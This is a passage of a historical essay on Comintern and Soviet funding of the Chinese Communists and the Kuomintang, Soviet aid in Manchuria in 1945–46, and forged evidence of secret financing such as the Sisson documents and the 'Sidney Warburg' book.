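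Moscow's payments were irregular from the start. In November 1923 a Comintern agent warned Moscow that the party had received nothing from the Comintern's executive since September, and nothing for six months from the Red International of Labour Unions, a sister body that funded trade union work. One party magazine came out late and another stopped. In 1924 the party had to borrow from Mikhail Borodin, Moscow's adviser to the Kuomintang.

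The approved budget rose to 6,000 yuan a month in 1926 and 12,000 in early 1927. The party also received special grants, including 49,700 yuan to open a party school and nearly 100,000 for a failed uprising in Canton in December 1927. Pei cites an estimate that the Comintern gave the party almost a million yuan in total in 1927. That was about a fiftieth of what Moscow had given the Kuomintang and its ally Feng Yuxiang.

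### Dollars, delays and begging letters

The Kuomintang turned on the Communists in 1927 and drove them underground, which raised their expenses. Leaders needed separate flats so that one police raid would not catch several of them, and arrested members needed lawyers or bribes.

Iosif Piatnitsky, who ran the Comintern department that sent money abroad, allotted the party $25,641 for the first quarter of 1928 and $12,820 a month for the second quarter. Yang gives the total as $38,461, but he seems to have counted only one month of the second quarter. The total should be about $64,100, which matches the 125,000 roubles recorded in another document for the same half-year. For the second half of the year, Piatnitsky allotted $128,205.

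In the summer of 1928 the party asked for much more: nearly two million yuan for the rest of the year and a reserve of another million. Piatnitsky complained to Stalin that the Chinese had multiplied the number of counties by a sum for each, without showing that every county had a committee. He thought that the more money the Comintern gave its parties, the less they tried to reach the masses, and that meeting this request would ruin the Chinese party. Stalin still had 90,000 roubles sent as emergency aid. With it, the party's funds came to about 60,000 yuan a month in the second half of the year.

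In 1929 Moscow cut its funding for the party to about 33,000. The party's leaders wrote to Stalin that police had arrested or killed more than a third of the new central leadership within six months. The Comintern officials in charge of funding replied that the Chinese had mistaken the emergency grant for a permanent increase.

Much of the trouble with the subsidy arose in Shanghai. The Comintern's representative there, known as Max, paid it in small amounts every three days to control spending. When silver fell and the dollar rose from 2.2 to 2.8 yuan, $15,000 became worth 42,000 yuan, but he kept paying 33,000, so the party lost about a fifth of its money. Zhou Enlai, later China's premier, saw Stalin in Moscow in August 1930 and returned with a promise of full payment. He found that Max had put Comintern funds into a trading company meant as his cover and held $140,000 worth of goods that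 nobody would buy. By September the party was owed 179,700 yuan.

After Moscow removed Max, the party received its $15,000 a month regularly until at least the middle of 1931. That June the police arrested the party's general secretary, Xiang Zhongfa, who confessed to receiving exactly this sum. Historians long hesitated to use a prisoner's uncorroborated statement, but Comintern files published decades later confirm it.

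### Land instead of a subsidy

The party's armies in the countryside cost far more than its offices. In July 1928 local Communists reported that the Fourth Red Army, which Zhu De and Mao led, needed at least 700 yuan a day. That comes to 21,000 a month, about as much as Moscow's general subsidy for the entire party in the first half of that year. The soldiers had to find their own supplies, so they took grain and money from landlords. Zhu's men had been getting by on opium sales.

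By 1930 the Comintern was telling the party's leaders in Shanghai to also get money from the red areas. The leaders replied that these areas sent too little, too seldom. Safer routes opened the next year, and several hundred thousand silver yuan soon came through. Police raids then broke up the Shanghai headquarters, and the leadership moved to the party's territory in Jiangxi, in the south-east. The Comintern's regular subsidy ended because the party could support itself in the countryside and had lost most of its organisation in the cities.

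The Red Army lost Jiangxi in 1934 and retreated to the poor north-west, out of contact with Moscow. It got a strong radio working in June 1936, and in its first telegram asked for three million yuan a month. In November the Comintern promised $550,000 in all. The party leader Zhang Wentian cabled that 80,000 or 90,000 people depended on the money to eat. The first instalment arrived in December. Yang counts over $2 million in promises for 1936–37. Stalin approved another $500,000 in February 1938 and $1 million in July 1941, soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

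These were large sums, but they came at long intervals and covered only part of what the party needed. In 1940 Zhou reported a monthly shortfall of $358,280 for the party and its army. Stalin replied that he would give $300,000, less than one month's shortfall.

### Who gave the orders?

Several veterans remembered Chen as unwilling to take Moscow's money. Bao described him banging the table in 1921 and refusing to put the party under the Comintern. Another founder, Li Da, recalled Chen complaining that the party took only about 2,000 yuan a month and had to obey in everything. Yang distrusts Bao's account, given in old age, and asks how full-time revolutionaries could have paid their rent without help. Chen signed receipts for Comintern money in 1923, and in 1925 he requested an increase in the monthly budget from 2,250 to 3,650 yuan. Yang is right that Chen did not refuse the subsidy for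 long. Chen may still have resented it, and the complaint Li recalled makes sense only if Chen was already taking the money.

The Comintern expected obedience. In 1923 it required the Communists to join the Kuomintang as individual members, and they did so even though their subsidy stopped that autumn. Money therefore cannot have been their only reason to obey. Moscow had led the only successful communist revolution, and the Chinese Communists had accepted its authority when they joined the Comintern.

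From 1927, Comintern representatives had to approve individual expenses. The Chinese leaders protested that the Russians did not trust them and managed money terribly. They suggested that Moscow send an accountant and let the Chinese divide the funds themselves. In February 1928 the paymaster complained that comrades from the provinces found out what the Russians wanted to hear before asking for money. If the Russians were keen on uprisings, every report described preparations for one, and when the line changed to patient organising, the reports changed too. If he was right, the subsidy was distorting the information on which Moscow based its orders.

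Yang concludes that the aid never really constrained the party. This is more plausible for the later 1930s, when the party had its own army and territory, than for the years when a foreign representative could decide whether it rented a flat.

### What the party raised itself

Maring told the Comintern in June 1923 that fewer than a tenth of the party's 420 members paid dues. Local branches sent the centre 1,626 yuan in the second half of 1924, about 5% of its income for the whole year, so the external share had hardly changed since Chen's first accounts. In August 1927 the head of the organisation department hoped to collect perhaps 3,000 yuan a month, while Moscow was sending about 20,000. Even at that rate, the party would have raised only 13% of the combined total.

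Communists could raise far more for a popular cause than for their own party. They led the committee for the workers' strike and boycott against the British in Hong Kong and Canton, which lasted from June 1925 to October 1926. The committee took in several million yuan, dozens of times the party's own budget, mostly from the Kuomintang government in Canton, overseas Chinese, fines, and sales of confiscated goods. This money fed and housed tens of thousands of strikers, so the party could not treat it as income, but it gave the Communists a large following that Moscow's subsidy could never have paid for. Moscow also helped indirectly, because it was supporting the Canton government.

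Branches that lost their outside money could survive, though with great hardship. In 1935 the Communists in Hebei, in northern China, were cut off from the party's central leadership. The provincial secretary, Gao Wenhua, recalled that he and his wife sold their four-month-old son for 50 yuan, and that the money kept the party's northern office going for three months.

### The same sponsor in America

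Moscow was funding American communists in the same years, but they started out much stronger. Radzilowski (2018) puts the combined membership of the two American parties at about 34,000 in 1919, when China had no communist party.

In May 1920 one of those parties merged with a breakaway faction of the other to form the United Communist Party. The new party asked for $210,000 that August in *Financial Needs of the American Delegation* (1920). According to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Early American Marxism*, a Comintern committee cut this to $110,000 and released $25,000 as an emergency grant. The remaining rivals formed a single party in 1921, and the best evidence of what arrived is a letter from its secretary, Weinstone (1922), in *Receipt for Comintern Subsidies, 1919-1921*. He confirmed two payments of $25,000 and one of $30,000 to an agency that also worked in Canada and Mexico.

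Harvey Klehr, John Earl Haynes and Fridrikh Firsov gave a far higher figure in a 1995 book. They found a Comintern list of four shipments to America totalling 2,728,000 roubles, which they took to be worth several million dollars. Tim Davenport, who edited the American documents, objects that they misjudged the rouble's value. The journalist John Reed was supposed to carry 1,008,000 of those roubles, but he had only about $15,500 in diamonds and cash when Finnish police arrested him. If the other shipments were valued at the same rate, all four were worth about $42,000. Davenport's case is much stronger, because Weinstone was telling the sponsor what had reached him.

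The share of the American Communist party's income that came from outside depends on which accounts are included. In the spring of 1921, the Communist Party of America's cash statement (1921) recorded $19,500 for a "special organization fund", which Davenport takes to be Comintern money. That was 69% of the national office's income. The share falls to 15% if one includes the income of the party's immigrant federations, which had their own presses and buildings. The Chinese party had no comparable federations to support it.

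In *The Workers Party of America's Comintern Appropriation Request for 1924*, the party's secretary, Ruthenberg (1924), asked Moscow for $64,000, about three times the Chinese party's income that year, though the Americans may have received much less. Davenport thinks Moscow usually supplied between a quarter and a third of the American party's income in this period. The Chinese party got more per member, and its money went further because organisers' wages were so low in China.

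The payments to the Americans continued, with interruptions, for almost seventy years. The New York Review of Books reports that the party's leader, Gus Hall, asked for $4 million in 1987 and received $3 million the next year. Moscow stopped paying after he criticised Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, by which time the party had long been politically negligible.

Soviet money and guidance were therefore not enough to bring a communist party to power. They may still have been necessary in China, where the party had no immigrant federations to keep it going and its work faltered whenever the money stopped. But the Chinese Communists also had an opportunity that no subsidy could have given the American party, because large parts of China were outside the central government's control and a party with an army could seize land and live off it.

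## What did Soviet arms, advisers and territory add in China?

In the 1920s Moscow spent far more on the Kuomintang, or Nationalist Party, than on its main rival, the Chinese Communists. Between 1923 and 1927 it helped the Kuomintang build an army, which then turned on the Communists and nearly destroyed them. The Soviet occupation of Manchuria in 1945–46 helped the Communists much more, although Moscow had just signed a treaty with the Nationalists.

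### The bargain with Sun Yat-sen

Sun Yat-sen, the Kuomintang's founder, led a weak government in the southern city of Canton. He had asked the United States, Britain and Japan for money, and all three refused. The Soviet government was more interested. *Between the Kuomintang and the CPC* (Gerasimov, 2022) dates the first Soviet approach to August 1918, when the foreign commissar, Georgy Chicherin, wrote to Sun. China did not yet have a Communist Party.

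In January 1923 Sun met the Soviet envoy Adolf Joffe in Shanghai. Sun declared that it would not be in China's interest for Soviet troops to leave Outer Mongolia, which China claimed. In return, he wanted advisers, weapons and money. The alliance that followed, known as the First United Front, also brought the Communists into the Kuomintang as individual members.

Gerasimov argues that Moscow mainly wanted Sun's help in its negotiations with the internationally recognised government in Beijing. There is some evidence for this. When Mikhail Borodin arrived in Canton as chief political adviser in October 1923, he brought a letter asking Sun to support those talks. But Moscow signed its treaty with Beijing in May 1924, and most of the money and all the rifles reached Canton after that, so by then it must have wanted something more from Sun.

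Borodin reported that the Kuomintang no longer existed as an organised force. A party congress in January 1924 gave it a hierarchy of branches and committees on the Bolshevik model, but the party still had no army of its own. Sun relied on allied generals from other provinces, who had occupied the districts around Canton and kept most of the taxes.

### A year's wait for two million roubles

The best account of the money is *Moscow – Canton, the 1920s* (2013), by the Russian historian Alexander Yurkevich. He shows that the Soviet Politburo approved two million Mexican dollars for Sun on 8 March 1923. The Mexican dollar, a silver coin widely used in China, was worth about one rouble. Sun learned of this decision in May and then waited almost a year. In February 1924 the foreign commissariat still hoped to send him 100,000 roubles in cash and 400,000 in goods. Lev Karakhan, the Soviet envoy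 in Beijing, warned that Sun no longer believed the promises, and in March the Politburo released 500,000 roubles.

Anyone who had only the resolution of March 1923 would date the subsidy a year too early. Most of the Soviet files record decisions of this kind. Yurkevich found only three documents in the main published survey that report what Moscow had already spent or delivered:

- In October 1924 Canton received arms and other supplies worth about 1.6 million roubles. The naval vessel *Vorovsky* brought them, including 8,000 rifles by most counts.
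- By May 1925 the foreign commissariat had spent the two million roubles on the advisers, a military academy, a new division, the Kuomintang and the Communists.
- In the budget year 1924–25 the Soviet Union sent arms worth about 6.5 million roubles to China, including freight. Canton shared these with Feng Yuxiang, a general in the north.

In June 1925 the Politburo allotted another 477,000 roubles to form two new divisions for Chiang Kai-shek, the Kuomintang's rising general, and to ship their weapons. It had also begun to supply other arms on two years' credit, though Yurkevich found no evidence that the Chinese ever paid.

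### Who paid for Whampoa?

The most important project was the military academy on Whampoa island, near Canton, which opened in spring 1924 with 499 cadets and Chiang as its head. Taiwanese historians sympathetic to the Kuomintang maintain that Chinese money funded the academy. Their main argument is that no Chinese document records the receipt of Soviet cash.

The Chinese records show that the academy was badly short of funds. The government had promised it 30,000 Canton dollars a month, but by the summer it was getting about 6,000. Liao Zhongkai, the Kuomintang's representative there, complained to his wife that he had to wait until two or three in the morning for generals to finish their opium and sign his financial papers. The academy borrowed 60,000 dollars from one friendly commander between June and December, but this was not nearly enough for a school that was also raising its first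 regiment.

The Soviet advisers' papers help explain how the academy survived. Their office diary for 18 November 1924 describes Liao and Vasily Blyukher, the chief military adviser, arguing over late payments of a subsidy of 100,000 Canton dollars a month. By Yurkevich's reading, the academy had received 147,000 of the 200,000 due for October and November. Blyukher also complained that the Kuomintang had not paid its own share. Song Ziwen, who ran the government's bank, admitted that the party never had and asked Blyukher not to tell anybody.

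This is much better evidence than the lack of recorded payments in the Chinese files. Moscow officially recognised only the government in Beijing, so both sides had reason not to record payments to Canton. Kuomintang leaders had also objected angrily in 1924 when they learned that Borodin was revising their party's budget.

Borodin, by contrast, overstated the Soviet contribution. In 1929 he told the American journalist Louis Fischer that founding the academy and supporting it at the start had cost three million roubles. By Blyukher's figures, that would have paid for a division of 5,500 men for more than two years. Chiang would not have needed the loans if he had had that much money.

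The advisers' accounts for a single month show where Moscow's money went. Yurkevich discusses them in an earlier article, *The South China Advisory Group* (2011). I have converted nothing here except Canton dollars, at the accounts' own rate of 1.25 to the Hong Kong dollar:

| Spending, 13 November to 12 December 1924 | Hong Kong dollars |
|---|---|
| Whampoa academy and its troops | 37,600 |
| Other Kuomintang military and political projects | 19,840 |
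| The advisers and the Soviet consulate | 21,428 |
| Food for the crew of the *Vorovsky* | 2,000 |
| Total | 80,868 |

The local Communist committee had not submitted a budget, so the advisers planned to lend it up to 1,000 Canton dollars, or 800 Hong Kong dollars. The promised monthly subsidy for Whampoa was worth about 80,000 yuan, more than twice what the Communist Party's general funds received in all of 1924.

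### Was the money decisive in Canton?

The Kuomintang government's income averaged 665,000 Canton dollars a month in 1924, and its allies controlled much of that. In June 1925 its forces drove out the Yunnan and Guangxi generals, with Blyukher planning much of the campaign. The government's income that October was 3.6 million Canton dollars.

Over the next year the Canton government spent about 61 million dollars on its army. Moscow planned to send at least 9.1 million roubles' worth of arms and freight to China in the same period, for Canton and Feng together. Even if Canton had received all of it, this would have equalled less than a fifth of its own military spending at the 1924 exchange rate.

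So Soviet aid was probably crucial in 1924 and much less so by 1926. Yurkevich agrees with another Russian historian, Natalia Mamaeva, that its timing mattered more than its size. This seems right, because the early money helped create the Whampoa regiments that won control of the taxes. But larger allied armies fought beside them, and quarrels among Canton's generals had given the government its chance.

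### What the Communists got out of it

The Communists received little cash from this arrangement, but they gained positions that they could never have bought. They sat on the Kuomintang's executive committee and helped run its department for organising peasants. Zhou Enlai headed the political department at Whampoa, and in 1926 Mao Zedong directed the Kuomintang's school for peasant organisers. Membership also gave them cover, since an organiser with Kuomintang papers could work openly where a known Communist would have gone to prison.

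Some Soviet spending on the Kuomintang was for the Communists' benefit. In December 1924 the advisers budgeted 10,000 Canton dollars for the peasant department and its school, and 8,244 a month for an armoured-train unit under Communist officers. That unit became the core of a regiment led by Ye Ting, a Communist. Veterans of the regiment took part in the party's rising at Nanchang in August 1927, and some of the survivors later joined Mao in the countryside. One of them was Lin Biao, a Whampoa graduate who would command the Communist armies in Manchuria.

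### The army turns on the Communists

Moscow expected the Communists and the Kuomintang's left wing to take over the institutions it was paying for. Chiang accepted the money but kept command of the soldiers. He refused to give his new regiments even to Sun, who wanted them for a northern campaign in 1924. After Sun died in March 1925, Chiang's power grew quickly.

The advisers made matters worse. Blyukher had favoured the Whampoa troops, but Nikolai Kuibyshev, who replaced him later in 1925, wanted to share arms equally among the army's corps. He also tried to put Soviet officers in charge of its command posts. On 20 March 1926 Chiang declared martial law in Canton, arrested a number of Communists and surrounded the advisers' quarters. Moscow gave way, and Kuibyshev left. The Communists lost influence in the army, and Soviet aid continued.

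That July Chiang set out to conquer the rest of China. As his troops advanced, they lived increasingly off taxes and levies in the provinces they captured, so they depended less on Soviet supplies. Borodin backed a rival Kuomintang government in Wuhan and plotted to have Chiang arrested. On 7 April 1927 the Politburo voted to lend two million roubles to Wuhan's central bank.

Five days later Chiang's soldiers and Shanghai gangsters attacked the city's trade unions and Communists, and the killings spread to other cities. Shanghai's bankers, who feared the unions, lent Chiang millions of yuan that spring. The Wuhan government broke with the Communists in July, and Borodin went home.

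Leon Trotsky wrote that the Soviet bureaucracy had seen the Kuomintang as an organisation of officials and thought it could change events by putting Communists in Kuomintang offices. He had a grudge against Stalin, but his criticism was fair, because the Communists held the offices while Chiang controlled most of the army. Without Soviet help, the Communist Party might never have grown so large by 1927, but Chiang might also have lacked the army that crushed it.

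### An accident at Shenyang

On 9 August 1945 the Soviet army invaded Manchuria, which Japan had ruled through a puppet state. The region produced over a fifth of China's industrial output. On 14 August Moscow signed a treaty of friendship with Chiang's government, which gave Chiang the legal right to take over Manchuria. The Communists had almost nobody there, because the Japanese had destroyed their guerrilla bands several years earlier.

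Mao was cautious at first. The historian Victor Cheng's *Civil war in the north-east* describes how the Communist leadership banned its troops from making formal contact with the Soviets or entering large cities by train. Zeng Kelin, who led part of an advance force of about 4,000 men, did not receive the order because his radio equipment was inadequate. He persuaded Soviet officers to lend him artillery to capture Shanhaiguan, the pass at the eastern end of the Great Wall, on 30 August. He then took a train to Shenyang, Manchuria's largest city.

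The Soviet garrison was hostile when Zeng arrived on 5 September, but he kept arguing until it let him in. It soon let him empty a large Japanese arms depot, which took his men three days. Zeng's success persuaded the party to make Manchuria its main target. By 1946 the party had moved about 100,000 soldiers there, a sixth of its regular army.

A Soviet officer flew with Zeng to Yan'an, the Communist capital, on 14 September and told the leaders there to leave the big cities. The leaders agreed, but asked to keep some troops in the surrounding provinces. This looks more like improvisation by Moscow than a plan to install the Communists, with officers on the spot sometimes exceeding their orders.

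### Ports, deadlines and a rear area in Korea

The Soviets also delayed Chiang's troops by refusing to let them land at the port of Dalian. *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, a Soviet history written after Moscow and Beijing had fallen out, defends the refusal on the grounds that the treaty had made Dalian a commercial port. Chiang had to send his men overland through Shanhaiguan instead, which gave the Communists several more weeks.

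His troops took Shanhaiguan in mid-November from about 13,000 poorly armed defenders. At about the same time, he withdrew his delegation from the Soviet headquarters city of Changchun to protest Soviet obstruction. Moscow responded by ordering the Communists out of the cities along the main railway. They left their headquarters in Shenyang on 23 November and lost Jinzhou, a major railway town, three days later. As Cheng puts it, the Soviets were willing to sacrifice the Communists to limit the diplomatic damage.

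The Soviet army had planned to leave by 3 December 1945 but stayed until 3 May 1946. Chiang's government asked for the delay, as the Soviet history points out, because it feared that the Communists would seize the cities before its officials could get there. But the delay gave the Communists a winter to recruit and to settle in the countryside. As the last Soviet troops were leaving in April, Communist forces captured Changchun and Harbin.

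Chiang's armies soon retook Changchun and pushed the Communists north, cutting off their bases near the Korean border. The forces there then used Soviet-occupied North Korea as a rear area. Chinese accounts mention about 18,000 wounded soldiers and dependants taking refuge there in 1946, and some 20,000 tons of supplies being kept there. The Soviet Union also sent food through North Korean ports to Dalian, where Communist-run factories made artillery shells under Soviet protection. Chiang could not attack North Korea or Dalian without risking war with the Soviet Union.

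### How many weapons?

The most heated argument is about Japanese weapons. Soviet writers gave the highest figures, often saying that their army had given the Communists about 700,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns, over 3,700 guns and mortars, 600 tanks and 861 aircraft. Chinese counts are far lower. Zeng remembered taking about 20,000 rifles, 1,000 machine guns and 156 guns and mortars from the Shenyang depot.

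The Soviet figures for heavy weapons supposedly given as aid are identical to the figures for weapons captured from the Japanese. *Soviet-Chinese Relations* reports that two Soviet army groups captured 1,565 guns and 2,139 mortars and grenade throwers, 3,704 in all, along with 600 tanks and 861 aircraft. Either the Soviets handed over every captured tank and aircraft, including the wrecks, or somebody relabelled a list of captured equipment as a list of aid.

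The second explanation is much more likely. The Communists never fought in Manchuria with anything like 600 tanks, and they had no combat air force there. The rifle figure is also hard to believe. They had roughly 270,000 troops in the region at the end of 1945, so 700,000 rifles would have been more than two per man, yet their commanders complained of shortages. Some units had left weapons behind for other forces because they expected to find plenty in Manchuria.

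Zeng's figures are too low as a total because they cover only one depot. Communist troops also took weapons from other stores and from soldiers of the puppet state, often without Soviet paperwork. The Soviets opened some depots and later closed them, and the Communists could not always move what they had received to the front.

Politics also distorted the counts. During the civil war, Moscow had to hide its help because of its treaty with Chiang. After the quarrel with Beijing in the 1960s, Soviet historians wanted to show that Mao owed his victory to Moscow, and Chinese historians had as much reason to play the aid down. Chiang's side had been arguing its own case since the war. *Appendix B*, a Nationalist statement on Freda Utley's website, lists Soviet-made rifles and explosives captured from the Communists in 1946 and 1947. A few samples could prove that the Communists received some Soviet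 weapons, but not that they received a large number.

The Japanese arms were valuable, especially the artillery, which the Communists had mostly lacked. The weapons were probably enough to equip a large part of the army in Manchuria in its first year or two, though nobody can give a reliable total.

### What the Soviets took away

The Soviet army also stripped Manchuria of industrial equipment and shipped it home. *Planting radishes in the desert* reports that an American mission investigated in June 1946 and held the Soviet government responsible for the damage. *Stalin and China*, a newsletter article, gives estimates of the equipment's value ranging from nearly $1 billion to $2 billion at 1945 prices.

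The Soviet history claims that removing the factory machinery helped the Communists by keeping it out of Chiang's hands. This is a weak excuse, because the Soviets could have kept the machines from Chiang by giving them to the Communists in the north, who badly needed them. Instead the party had to buy industrial goods from the Soviet Union and pay in soya beans and grain.

Soviet engineers helped repair the railways. In 1948 they rebuilt a bridge over the Sungari River in two months, a job that Japanese engineers had expected to take eighteen. This helped the Communists move troops south for that autumn's offensive. The same book says the engineers restored over 15,000 kilometres of track, but it puts the whole network at 10,000 kilometres in 1945, so its totals may be unreliable.

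### American aid to Chiang

Chiang received much more foreign support than the Communists did. The US State Department calculated in 1949 that his government had received about $2 billion in American grants and credits since Japan's surrender, roughly half of it military. His government had also bought surplus equipment at a small fraction of the original cost. American ships and aircraft carried more than 400,000 of his soldiers to areas the Japanese were giving up, and US marines guarded ports and railways in northern China.

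These totals overstate what his soldiers had. Cheng notes that a wartime programme to equip 39 Chinese divisions was only 43% complete in September 1945. The army that attacked Shanhaiguan had American carbines but no bayonets, and the Americans had supplied ammunition only for exercises. Washington also stopped arms shipments for ten months from July 1946 while it tried to make peace between the two sides.

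Still, Chiang clearly had the richer sponsor. By the estimates above, the machinery the Soviets took from Manchuria was worth about half as much as all American aid to Chiang, and possibly as much. The Communists also captured large quantities of American weapons when Chiang's armies surrendered, so some of the American aid ended up with them.

### Did Manchuria decide the civil war?

There is a strong case that Soviet help made a difference in Manchuria. Lin Biao's Communist army there grew to about 700,000 men. Between September and November 1948 it destroyed Chiang's forces in the region, which were among his best, and then marched south to take Tianjin and Beijing. It could hardly have grown so large if Chiang had taken over Manchuria directly from the Japanese. The Soviets had kept him out for months, supplied the Communists with weapons and given them a border they could retreat across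 to recover.

But the Communists also won where there were no Soviet troops. Their next great victory was the Huaihai campaign in east-central China, in which Chiang had lost about half a million men by January 1949. The Communist armies that fought it had spent the war in central and eastern China, although some of their shells came from Dalian. They depended on peasants, many of whom had received land from the party, to carry food and ammunition to the front.

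Meanwhile, Chiang's government was falling apart. It paid for the war by printing money, and the resulting inflation ruined the officials and soldiers it relied on. His armies were often slow and badly coordinated. In November 1945, orders from his commander in Manchuria took about ten hours on average to reach the divisions of one of his two armies there. Chiang had also sent some of his best troops to a distant region where he struggled to supply them.

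Matsumura warns that hindsight makes the Communist victory look inevitable. It does the same to the Soviet contribution, but Moscow did not know in 1945 that Mao would win, and it repeatedly put its treaty with Chiang ahead of his interests. Without the Soviet occupation, the Communists would probably still have survived in northern China, since they had already done so through eight years of war with Japan, but they would have found it much harder to conquer the whole country by 1949.

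## Which stories of secret financing rest on forged or worthless evidence?

Some of the best-known stories of secret financing have no genuine document behind them, unlike the inflated counts of Soviet weapons in Manchuria, which started from a real list. The most influential one came from the United States government, which in 1918 published papers supposedly proving that Lenin and Trotsky took orders from the German General Staff.

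### How Sisson got his papers

Edgar Sisson, a former magazine editor, arrived in Petrograd in late 1917 for the Committee on Public Information, the American wartime propaganda agency. According to History News Network's *Lessons from White House disinformation a century ago* (2018), Raymond Robins of the American Red Cross gave him the first papers in February 1918, although Robins doubted them.

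The American ambassador, David Francis, cabled thirteen of the documents to Washington within days. In *The Ambassador in Russia (Francis) to the Secretary of State*, he wrote that he did not doubt their authenticity, though he had no originals. But most of the documents supposedly came from the Provisional Government's own counter-intelligence files, and Francis wondered why Alexander Kerensky had not used them against the Bolsheviks in July. He suggested that German agents in the government might have prevented it.

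Evgenii Semenov, the journalist who had helped publish the July accusation, then sold Sisson a more impressive set of documents, dated after the Bolsheviks took power. Some looked like signed originals, and Semenov said he had taken them from Bolshevik headquarters. The price is uncertain, but Kozlov and Korneev (2018), in *Правда о Ленине* ("The Truth about Lenin"), favour $25,000. They also repeat a British agent's story that his service bought the papers first, noticed the same badly formed Russian letter in all of them, and sold them to the Americans at a profit.

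The Committee on Public Information's *The German-Bolshevik Conspiracy* (1918) printed 68 documents. They describe German officers in Petrograd choosing the members of the Bolsheviks' executive committee, a German bank sending 50 million gold roubles, and the German navy arranging to move three submarines to the Pacific by the Trans-Siberian railway. The first document reports that Bolshevik officials have removed from the archives a German bank order to pay Lenin and Trotsky. A forger could use this report to explain why the bank order itself was missing.

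American newspapers began printing the documents on 15 September 1918, as American troops were arriving in Russia. *Secret Plotting Against U. S* (1918), a typical report, compared Lenin and Trotsky to Judas. The *New York Evening Post* was almost alone in doubting the story. George Creel, the head of the committee, told its owner that the paper was behaving as if it too had taken German money.

Creel also asked two scholars to examine the papers. EBSCO's *George F. Kennan Proves Russian Sisson Documents Are Fakes* explains that the historian J. Franklin Jameson knew no Russian, so the verdict depended on Samuel Harper, a professor of Russian at Chicago. The two men saw no reason to doubt 53 of the documents. Harper admitted in his memoirs that, out of patriotism, he had let himself be used. By then the papers had spread abroad, including in a German edition, *Die deutsch-bolschewistische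 Verschwörung* (1919), which Creel's committee published in Bern.

### Kennan's tests

Woodrow Wilson blocked a State Department inquiry in 1920. The originals disappeared when he left office and turned up in a safe in 1952. George Kennan, an American diplomat and historian, then studied them and published his findings in *The Sisson Documents* (1956).

Kennan's best evidence came from the typewriters. He found that the forgers had used five machines for the main set, and that all the papers from Russian offices were typed on two of them, even though some of those offices were supposedly hundreds of kilometres apart. He concluded that the "Russian" and "German" papers came from the same place. A clerk making copies could have produced this pattern innocently, but Semenov had sold some of these papers as signed originals.

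The handwriting was also suspicious. A British expert found hesitation in the signatures. The flourishes under some of them were almost identical to marks in the margins supposedly made by the letters' recipients. Kennan thought at most three or four people, and possibly only one, had written all the signatures and notes.

For the letterheads, he relied on a German pamphlet of 1919. The army had stopped using the name "Grosser Generalstab" in August 1914 and revived it only after the war. Its General Staff had no "Nachrichten-Bureau", the office that supposedly sent many of the letters, and the printed headings used old-fashioned spellings. The bureau's stamp had no emblem and looked as if somebody had fixed typewriter letters to the end of a metal tube. An adjutant had countersigned each letter, which was a Russian custom, not a German one. The supposed German officers also wrote in perfect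 Russian, though most of the Bolshevik leaders they were writing to could read German. Germany had every reason to deny the story, but others could check these details against genuine letters.

The forger had more trouble with the dates. Russia was changing to the Western calendar, and officials often wrote both dates to avoid confusion, but none of the Sisson papers has a double date. The German offices seem to use the Russian calendar until January 1918 and then change when the Russians do, although Germany already used the Western calendar. Several letters have dates between 3 and 12 February 1918, days that did not exist in Russia that year because 14 February followed 31 January.

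The contents also contradicted known events. One paper describes a conference between Lenin and German officers at the Kronstadt naval base in July 1917, which never happened. It is dated 25 October 1917 and addressed to the government of People's Commissars. The Russian historian Gennady Sobolev later pointed out that this government did not exist until the next day, and that Lenin and Trotsky discussed its name only that evening.

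When Allied officials could not find a "Colonel R. Bauer" in the German army lists, Semenov said the name was cover for an intelligence officer called Bauermeister. The real Bauermeister had spent that summer with an Austrian army in the Carpathians. In his memoirs, sixteen years later, he seemed to have heard of only one of the papers.

Kennan also asked why Germany never used its supposed power. At the peace talks in Brest-Litovsk, the Bolsheviks resisted German terms for weeks, until the German army attacked again. The two real German missions in Petrograd endured humiliating restrictions and left before the attack for their own safety. Yet in the Sisson papers, German staff officers stay in the city throughout the fighting and keep giving the Bolsheviks orders. This argument is hard to answer, although arguments from plausibility are usually weaker than physical tests because conspirators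 do hide things.

Semenov told the head of Scotland Yard that he had got the papers from Anton Ossendowski, a fellow journalist. Viktor Panov, a retired naval officer in Vladivostok, independently traced them to Ossendowski too. The papers listed Panov as a German agent, so he studied the handwriting himself and published his findings in 1921. Kennan agreed that Ossendowski was the main forger.

### The letters printed in Paris

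The French newspaper *Le Petit Parisien* had printed a related set of letters on 5, 6 and 8 February 1918. Some had appeared a month earlier in two newspapers in Rostov, a southern Russian city then under anti-Bolshevik control. Kozlov and Korneev agree with Kennan that Semenov had probably brought them south.

*German Gold for Lenin* (1918), a New Zealand reprint, gives the texts of the documents. In one, a Copenhagen firm reports a payment of 315,000 marks to "M. Lenin at Kronstadt". In another, the Warburg bank opens an account for "Comrade Trotsky". The supposed conspirators named their secret agents openly, whereas the genuine telegrams of July 1917 were so obscure that historians argue over what their references to flour and pencils meant.

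Nobody has produced the originals, and the copies do not agree. A payment of 207,000 marks is dated 8 September in Francis's telegram and 12 September in the newspaper. The sum offered in another letter is 150,000 kroner in one version and 150,000 marks in the other. Careless copying could explain one such difference, but the copies would still not be evidence.

Sisson printed most of this material in an appendix. He wrote that he had not relied on it as proof but thought it fitted his other documents. It fitted them well because the same people were probably behind both sets.

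One letter in Francis's telegram is signed "Kirdorff" and comes from a coal syndicate in the Ruhr. The signatory must be Emil Kirdorf, Hitler's supposed patron. Forgers and rumour-mongers tend to choose famous rich men, so the same names appear in stories about opposite movements.

### The banker who did not exist

In 1933 a respectable Amsterdam publisher published a short Dutch book about three conversations with Hitler. Its supposed author, "Sidney Warburg", the son of a New York banker, said he had given Hitler $10 million in 1929, $15 million in 1931 and $7 million in 1933 on behalf of American financiers. J. G. Schoup, who claimed to have translated the book, never produced an English manuscript, and the publisher withdrew the book.

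The Warburg banking family had no member named Sidney. Some writers decided that he must be James Warburg, who swore in 1949 that the whole story was false. He had an obvious interest in denying it, but the sums in the book are reason enough to reject it. The first payment alone would have been worth about 42 million marks, more than the highest estimate given earlier for the Nazis' total spending in 1932. If Hitler had received the $25 million promised in the first two conversations, he would have had to hide it from his own treasurer and creditors.

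### Jacob Schiff and Wall Street

Jacob Schiff, the head of the New York bank Kuhn, Loeb, did help the Tsar's enemies. He was Jewish and hated the Russian government's persecution of Jews. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 he raised loans for Japan and paid for revolutionary literature sent to Russian prisoners in Japanese camps. He welcomed the fall of the Tsar in March 1917.

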